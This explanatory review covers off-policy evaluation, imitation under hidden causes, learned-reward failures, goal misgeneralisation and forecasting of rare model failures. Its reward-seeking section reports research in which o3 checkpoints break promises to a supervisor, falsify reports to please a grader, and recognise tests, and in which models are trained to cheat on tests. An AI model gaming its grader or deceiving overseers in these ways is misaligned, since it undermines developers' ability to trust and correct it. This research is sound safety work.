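This equals the new policy's true average, because each weight cancels the old policy's probability. The cancellation fails for an action that the old policy never took. If the new policy opens boxes 1 and 2 40% of the time each and box 3 20% of the time, and box 3 is worth 0.9, its true average is 0.54, but the estimate from the old data is 0.36. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states the general result that the missing amount is the expected reward from the unsupported actions, which here is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because the average weight is 0.8 instead of 1, we can tell that 20% of the new policy's choices are unsupported, but not what they would earn.

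*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* proposes forbidding the unsupported actions, extrapolating their rewards from other data, or considering only new policies that stay close to the old one. Only extrapolation estimates what the third box is worth, and it depends on an assumption that developers cannot test with the data.

Importance weighting does not correct for hidden common causes either. In the five-arm bandit, suppose we want to estimate how often a policy that always pulls arm 1 would get a payout. The expert pulls arm 1 in 20% of rounds, so if we don't know which arm is the best, each of those rounds gets a weight of 5. The resulting estimate is 0.55, but the true value is 0.35. The estimate is too high because arm 1 is the best arm in most of the rounds where the expert pulls it. Weights based on the expert's actual probabilities, 0.6 when arm 1 is the best and 0.1 otherwise,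 would give the right answer, but they require knowing which arm was the best in each run.

Logs of language-model use can have the same flaw, for instance if people with harder problems tend to choose a stronger model. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, a randomised experiment and simulated outputs from each model are together enough to find each model's true effect. The logs then only make the estimate more precise.

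For a run of $H$ steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

These are the same ratios as in the density-ratio bound, and their product can vary enormously. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random at each step and the new policy always picks the first. Only about one run in $2^H$ matches the new policy for all $H$ steps. That run has a weight of $2^H$, and all other runs have a weight of zero. About one run in 1,000 matches over 10 steps, but only about one in $10^{15}$ over 50, so a real dataset would almost certainly contain no matches and the estimate would be zero. The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare datasets that contain a match give an enormous overestimate.

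Smaller changes delay the problem. If the new policy picks the two actions with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04 per step. It is about 7 after 50 steps but more than 300 million after 500.

Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the mean squared error can grow in proportion to $2^H$ even when each reward's weight includes only the decisions up to that point. If both policies choose between the same ready-made routines, each lasting at least $J$ steps, the worst case grows more slowly, as $2^{H/J}$, because only the choices between routines affect the weights. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, show that two popular alternatives to the basic method,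 including the one that leaves out later decisions, do not always have lower variance.

### When plain imitation is safe

Self-delusion cannot arise if the expert acted only on information that the model also receives. It does little harm if the model's observations soon reveal the hidden cause of the expert's actions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who slow down because a weather forecast warned them of ice. A self-driving car that imitates them without the forecast could treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. If the car can see the ice or measure the road's grip, its speed adds little further evidence.

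The risk is greatest when the expert's actions reveal much more about the hidden cause than the results of those actions do, for example when the expert almost never errs and the results are noisy. A very reliable expert can therefore be the hardest to imitate for a model that lacks the expert's information. Even without hidden causes, imitation needs data that cover the situations the model will reach.

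### Training on the model's own actions

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses factual and counterfactual signals. In each training run, a simulator draws the hidden cause and shows it to the expert but not to the model. The model predicts each observation, and the factual signal is its log loss on what actually happens. The model also samples each action, and the run continues from that action while the expert names the one it would have taken. The counterfactual signal is a loss based on the probability the model gave to the expert's action.

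In the two-box game, the model opens a random box and finds a frog half the time, so it learns to predict the prize with probability 1/2. If it gets a second try after a frog, the expert names the other box, and the model learns to switch. DAgger collects expert labels similarly, but does so to correct for distribution shift. When there is a hidden common cause, the model needs the expert's labels even if it has unlimited data and can represent any policy.

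A language model would have to learn to treat the same word differently depending on whether a user or the model wrote it. With a two-word vocabulary, three earlier tokens can form 8 possible histories, or 64 if each token is also labeled as the user's or the model's.

Recorded demonstrations do not supply the counterfactual signal. Once the model's action differs from the expert's, the rest of the recording no longer applies, and another recording that begins with the model's action may have a different hidden cause. Ortega and colleagues left open whether a model could be trained from recordings alone. Vuorio and colleagues later proved that such training is possible if the hidden cause stays fixed within each run and the dataset contains infinitely many runs of infinite length that keep returning to every combination of state and action. Their practical method doesn't need an expert to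 label new situations, but the learner must explore the environment.

Interactive training also has limits. Swamy and colleagues show that it can eventually match the expert's average reward if the learner can identify the hidden cause from its history and recover from early mistakes. In the single-choice box game, the learner can do neither, so no training method can raise its success rate above 1/2.

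Douglas and colleagues tested retraining without an expert on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct position in every game, and five had positions that only the expert knew. Before retraining, the model predicted that the lock would open after it had set the last five switches, as the lock always did for the expert. Retraining on the model's own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced the error in this prediction from 1.39 to 0.18 (Kullback–Leibler divergence), but the model still opened the lock in only 17.1% of attempts, up from 16.3%. Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces self-delusion in language models in the same way, but they tested only small models on games.

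An expert who already knows the answer also never shows how to find it. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) describes a puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the player can listen before opening one. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens, so a student trained on the expert's choices learns to open a door at random. Asking the expert about more situations doesn't help, because the expert's answer is always to open a door.

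A recent method for training language models has the same structure. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model, called the teacher, sees a worked solution and scores each step of an answer that the student wrote without it. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on partial answers that had led the student to a wrong result. With the solution, the teacher recovered the correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. The paper proves that under this training a student can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over the solutions that are possible given what the student sees.

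This limit is less strict in mathematics than in the box game, because a student that is capable enough can work out the answer from the problem. But the teacher may still be a poor guide to working it out. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, notes that a teacher that has the answer writes without hesitation, and a student that copies this confidence may stop checking its work when it still needs to.

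## Learned rewards and learned goals that fail outside training

Imitation learning needs an expert's choices, but reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each result. For many tasks nobody can write that reward as a formula, so it comes from a reward model fitted to people's judgements. The reward model may be wrong about behaviour that was rare in its data, and a policy can then score highly while doing badly. Even if the reward is correct, several goals may earn the same reward in training, and the policy may learn one that its developers did not intend.

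### Small error, large regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. Let $R(s,a)$ be the true reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat R$ the learned reward, and $D$ the distribution of state-action pairs in the reward model's training data. The expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\max R-\min R}\right]$$

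They also rescale regret so that it is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst:

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

A reward model with a small expected error and an optimal policy with large regret has what they call an error-regret mismatch.

Suppose an assistant can answer a certain request in three ways.

| Answer | Share of the reward model's data | True reward | Learned reward |
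|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 60% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Refusal | 39.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful, in an unusual style | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is wrong by 1 on 0.1% of its data, so its average error is 0.001, or 0.0011 after dividing by the range of 0.9. A policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the harmful answer, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 1, the worst possible.

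The reward model's average error on this policy's answers is 1, a thousand times what it was in training. The density ratio for the harmful answer is also a thousand, so the density-ratio bound is exact here. If only the users' requests changed, they might not trigger the reward model's mistakes. Optimisation is more dangerous because it selects for answers that the reward model overrates.

### When low error is enough

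The positive half of the result applies if $D$ gives every state-action pair nonzero probability. For any limit $L$ on regret, there is then an error level $\epsilon > 0$ such that fully optimizing any reward model with expected error at most $\epsilon$ gives a policy with regret below $L$. The average error can approach zero only if the error on each pair does too, so the learned reward eventually ranks the policies well enough to keep regret under the limit.

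A summary of the paper by its first author, Lukas (2025), gives a sufficient condition:

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\max J-\min J}{\max R-\min R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. In the three-answer example, the terms in $\gamma$, $J$ and $R$ reduce to $1/\sqrt2$, and the rarest answer has a probability of 0.001, so an expected error below about 0.0007 rules out the worst policy. A direct calculation gives nearly the same limit. To rank the harmful answer first, the reward model has to overrate it by 0.9 relative to the helpful one, which produces an average error of at least 0.0009, or 0.001 after division by the range.

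The factor $\min D$ makes this guarantee impractical when each whole answer counts as one action. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so at least one has a probability of no more than about $10^{-47}$. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would then require an expected error below $10^{-48}$, which no test set could confirm.

### When no error level is low enough

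In practice, developers first fix an acceptable error $\epsilon$. Suppose a policy has regret of at least $L$, and the state-action pairs it uses have a total probability below $\epsilon$ in the data. A reward model could give those pairs the highest possible reward and be right about all others. Its rescaled error on those pairs is at most 1, so its expected error is below $\epsilon$. But the bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher under this model. Fluri and colleagues call such a data distribution unsafe.

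Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot whose developers train the reward model to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space will be very rare in the data. The reward model could rate them highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the chatbot could then learn to give them.

Adding cat-emoji answers to the data would fix the problem for that style but not for others. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ policies with high regret, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state, every data distribution is unsafe. The probabilities of all their state-action pairs can't add up to more than 1, so the pairs of at least one policy have a total probability of $\epsilon$ or less. For an $\epsilon$ of 0.001, a thousand separate styles of harmful answer are enough.

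These are worst-case results. "Unsafe" means that a bad reward model with low error exists, not that training is likely to produce it. A neural network that has learned to give harmful answers low scores in fifty languages would probably do the same in a fifty-first. Lukas says deep learning often does better than the worst case, and leaves open how much of the trouble with real chatbots the theorems explain. The theorems do show that low error on held-out data is not a guarantee by itself. People can also judge a sample of the trained policy's own answers, and in the three-answer example, judging just one would expose the mistake.

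### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers usually try to prevent this problem by penalising distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\lambda\,\omega(\pi)$$

where $\omega$ measures the distance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\omega$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the task has only one step, the best policy has a simple form:

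$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose the reference policy gives the three answers in the same proportions as the reward model's data.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Learned reward for the harmful answer | Helpful | Refusal | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 98% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

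With $\lambda=0.1$, the policy gives the helpful answer far more often than before and almost never gives the harmful one. A penalty of 1 is also safe but prevents most of the improvement, and a penalty of 0.01 is too weak. In the last row, the reward model overrates the harmful answer by 2 instead of 1. Its average error is only 0.002, but the larger reward outweighs the penalty. Capping the learned reward at 1 would prevent this but would not help in the row above.

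Fluri and colleagues prove that the last row reflects a general problem. For any fixed penalty, there is a finite constant $C$ such that the data distribution is unsafe if the state-action pairs of some worst-possible deterministic policy have a total probability of at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$ in the data. With the penalty, the dangerous behaviour must be rarer in the data by a factor of $1+C$ for the result to apply, but this is not hard to meet in a language with countless ways to phrase an answer.

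They also prove a positive result for penalised training. It again requires data that cover every state-action pair, and a reference policy that is not already the best under the true reward with the penalty. A low enough error then guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy, though the improvement may be slight. In the example, the reference policy has a regret of about 0.18, so a trained policy with a regret of 0.17 would satisfy the guarantee.

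### The coin at the end of the level

Even a correct reward does not determine what a policy will do in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates a new level for every attempt. The agent sees only the screen. It starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward.

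During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Some agents that ignore the coin will still run into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

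The researchers then varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random levels reduced it further. When the coin is always at the end, running right and going for the coin earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. Suppose an agent that runs right misses half the randomly placed coins. With 2% random levels, its average reward drops from 10 to 9.9. The loss is small, but going for the coin earns just as much in the other levels, so training consistently favours it.

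Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal, whereas in an ordinary failure of capability it gets stuck or dies. To tell the two apart formally, they compare how probable a run is for an agent pursuing some reward with how probable it is for a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, this gave a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed for an agent that went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for one that got stuck after its starting point changed. The method requires a list of possible goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

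### Which goal did the agent learn?

An agent that runs to the end of a level could be heading for the wall or simply moving right. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those values. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, so anyone using the critic to predict the agent's behavior would have been wrong.

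Sometimes it isn't clear which behaviour is correct. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The developers may have wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, but the training rewards didn't distinguish between the two.

The substitute also doesn't have to match the true goal perfectly in training. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was sensible. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

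The amount of variation needed in training depends on the kind of variation. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere at random, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner still gets close to cheese placed near it, whereas even a few coins in completely random places penalise running right more clearly.

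The length of training also affects which goal an agent learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The agent first learned to move up and left, then to head for the top-left region and pass through the cheese if it could. It went directly to the cheese only in a third phase. If its developers had stopped training earlier, it would have had the wrong goal despite the varied training data.

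### Goal misgeneralisation in other systems

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same kind of failure in several other systems, including one where it was caused by episodes longer than those in training. In the paper's Monster Gridworld, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields earn no reward, but they destroy a monster on contact. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so it learned to concentrate on shields. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept favoring shields over apples.

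The agent's own success created the new situation, and no 25-step test would have revealed the problem. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot and kept following it as it lost points, even though its observations included those losses.

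A milder version of this failure occurred in a language model without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" before the answer. Every example had included at least one question, so always asking a question first fitted the examples as well as asking only when necessary.

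In both goal misgeneralisation and error-regret mismatch, a capable policy does something harmful or useless, so the two can look alike to an observer. They differ in how the failure scores on the training reward.

| | Error-regret mismatch | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | wrong about some behaviour | right |
| Score of the failed behaviour on that reward | high | low |
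| Example | the harmful answer scores 1 | the agent runs past the coin and scores 0 |
| Data that would help | correct ratings of the overrated behaviour | situations where the two goals earn different rewards |

Developers who keep computing the training reward after deployment would therefore notice an agent that misses coins, but not the harmful answer, because the faulty reward model would still rate that answer highly.

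### Reward-seeking in language models

Developers train language models on coding tasks with an automatic grader, which might run tests and reward code that passes. Such a model could learn to write the code users want, or to produce whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A high reward alone doesn't show reward-seeking, because a model can earn one from habit. The researchers' post for OpenAI, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), compares the problem to CoinRun.

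Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what developers want, so the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic articles, memos and style guides describing a grader that prefers one way of writing code and users who prefer another. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so that the models could not imitate an example.

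Let $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ be the rate at which a model uses style $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two parties' preferences must conflict. An earlier version described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

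Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognise this as a test. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as one when the researchers tried this, and it wrote the code that users preferred.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified all three correctly on short Python tasks. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean towards the grader. Compared with the original model, that version's gaps had still moved towards users, as they should. Changes between versions of a model are therefore better evidence than the size of a single gap.

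The main experiment covered four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but the results were mixed on the other two.

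In another test, this one about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as in the 87% condition. The documents therefore had not taught it to be dishonest, but they could nearly eliminate its dishonesty by changing its belief about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

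These results concern unfinished versions of one model, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Results from other models provide some support. After training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, its average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points on one style. For Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 to 15 points. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking but does not always do so, and Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for a comparison to explain why.

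### When varied training helps

Placing the coin randomly during training worked because running right then sometimes lost reward. More generally, varied training helps if it includes situations where the unintended goal leads to different behaviour, and if that behaviour earns less reward. A reward-seeking model never meets the second condition as long as it predicts the grader correctly. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model with the intended goal in every environment developers add.

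A reward-seeker loses reward when it is wrong about the grader. In one transcript, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for an odd number, but a block of metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose an even number. Developers could add many false clues like this and reward the answer the user asked for. The model might then learn to do what the user asks, or it might only become better at telling true clues about the grader from false ones.

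Training can spread a trait that the reward does not mention. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes gene frequencies. In its simplest form, if a training step weights each answer by its reward $w$, the average of a trait $s$ changes by

$$\Delta\bar s=\frac{\text{Cov}(w,s)}{\bar w}$$

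Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.7, while the others average 0.6. The covariance between grader reasoning and reward is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the average reward is 0.61, so one step raises the share of answers with grader reasoning from 10% to about 11.5%. A slightly higher average reward is enough to cause this increase, even if the reward was not designed to favor such reasoning.

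Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, and presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

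A smaller calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model can solve a task through a habit that works in only one environment, or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and works in every environment. An approach that earns nothing has a weight of 1, the habit starts at 0.1, and reward-seeking starts at 0.0001. Each training step doubles the weight of any approach that earns full reward in that step's environment. After 20 steps in a single environment, the habit is still a thousand times as common as reward-seeking. If the 20 steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each environment's habit doubles only twice, to 0.4, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, to about 105, so the model seeks reward about 99% of the time.

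But doing what the user wants also works everywhere. In the small calculation it would also double 20 times, so variety would favour it over narrow habits just as strongly. With a perfect grader, the balance between the intended goal and reward-seeking would stay where it started. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise emphasises the strategies a model already has when reinforcement learning begins, since common strategies tend to become more common.

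Grader errors upset this balance. Suppose they deny honest work its reward in 5% of tasks, while a reward-seeking strategy earns the reward every time. If each training step multiplies a strategy's weight by 2 to the power of its average reward, reward-seeking gains a factor of $2^{0.05}$ per step over pursuing the intended goal. The gain is only a factor of 2 after 20 steps, but after 200 it is about a thousand, enough to overtake a strategy that began a thousand times as common. On this account, adding more varied tasks is safest when their graders are accurate and the model already tends to pursue the intended goal. Adding many environments with carelessly built graders could strengthen reward-seeking instead.

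These are toy models, and they assume that a strategy learned in one environment carries over completely to the others. Results from real models are partly encouraging. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits in varied, realistic conversations improved behaviour well beyond the training tasks, and that the improvement persisted under adversarial pressure. But a reward-seeker that recognised what the evaluations were testing could also score better on them, so running the contrastive test before and after this training would help to distinguish the two explanations.

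## Forecasting rare failures from small test sets

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, but a deployed model may receive billions. With enough requests, even very rare failures will happen. The worst of these may be of a kind that never occurred in the test, even if the test requests were a fair sample of real use.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $m$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^m$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

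$$p=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

If a model passes a test of 1,000 requests without a failure, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests. Ruling out rare failures this way takes more trials than the deployment has requests. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment of a million requests has at most a 5% chance of containing any failure, developers would need about 58 million trials without a failure.

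Published safety evaluations sometimes find no failures. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite one in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. The true misgrading rate could still be about 1 in 900. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that we also can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$ when the count is zero.

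### Elicitation probability

Language models usually sample their answers, so a request that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

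*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these hidden differences between queries to forecast failures. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. This can be estimated by sampling many answers and counting those that show the behaviour. Another method takes less compute. It chooses one harmful answer in advance and multiplies the model's probabilities for that answer's tokens, which takes a single pass through the model. This method can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling, but it misses every harmful answer with different wording.

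Let $p_i$ be the elicitation probability of the $i$-th of $n$ queries in deployment. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the largest $p_i$. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each query gets one answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The three can differ greatly, as in these two deployments of 10,000 queries.

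| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency, $\tau=0.5$ | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% for every query | 0.01% | 0 | 63% |
| 60% for one query, 0 for the rest | 60% | 0.01% | 60% |

In the first deployment, a failure is likely even though no single query is likely to cause one. Blocking the worst query would solve the problem only in the second deployment.

### Extrapolating the highest probabilities

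The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share is linear in the score:

$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The slope $a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest score to expect among $n$ queries. Then

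$$\log\frac1n=aQ(n)+b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

The paper prints $\log n-b$ in the last formula, apparently by mistake, since the line before it has a plus sign. Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, calculate $Q(n)$ for the planned deployment, and convert it back into a probability.

Converting back shows that $-\log p$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. The values of $-\log p$ are 6.91 and 4.61, so each tenfold step multiplies them by 2/3. The next two values are 3.07 and 2.05, so the top 0.01% of queries should reach 4.6% and the top 0.001% should reach 13%. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to forecast that the worst of 100,000 will elicit the behavior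 about one time in eight. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%, whereas extending the tenfold rise in $p$ directly would give 100% for the top 0.001% and an impossible 1,000% one step later.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, gives some support for the straight line. For many distributions, the highest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high level $x$ is about $e^{-x}$ after rescaling, so the logarithm of this share is a straight line in $x$. Jones and colleagues have only an informal reason to expect the Gumbel type here. They compare drawing more queries to training a model for longer, which reduces log loss in a similarly regular way.

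A small error in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the top 0.1% in the example reached 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for the top 0.001% would be 4% instead of 13%. If they reached 2%, the forecast would be 29%. In a test of 1,000 queries, the probability for the top 0.1% depends on the single highest score.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on attempts to misuse models. For each of 19 kinds of dangerous information, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to extract it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these as a test set to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two released Claude models and their base models, mostly measuring risk as the probability of one fixed harmful answer.

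For comparison, they also made forecasts from a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all test queries follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
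| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of a thousand on average. However, the probabilities were very small, and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02.

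Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead developers to release an unsafe model. The straight-line fit underestimated worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, which may provide little information about extreme ones. Its estimates hardly improved with more test queries, while the straight-line fit's average error fell from about 2.0 with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

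The straight line's tendency to overestimate probably has a statistical cause. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that with ten scores and the usual estimates of how rare each score is, the fitted line is too steep on average, so its forecasts are too high. Estimating rarity differently can remove this bias, but not the random error from using so few scores.

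In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted any that contained the key information, whatever the wording. Elicitation probabilities were higher here, and the forecasts' average error was 0.17 powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit the information more than half the time.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, across 100,000 system prompts (the instructions developers give a model before a user's request). The average error was 0.06 for the straight line and 0.12 for the log-normal fit. A model may act differently in an open-ended task than when it chooses between two listed options.

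The researchers had to measure the true risk to check their forecasts, so all these deployments were simulations, at most a thousand times the size of the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line across six powers of ten instead of two or three, and nobody has checked it over that range.

### Queries missing from the test

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. Developers can take test queries from past use, but deployment queries can still differ because attackers adapt to each new model and users find new tasks for it.

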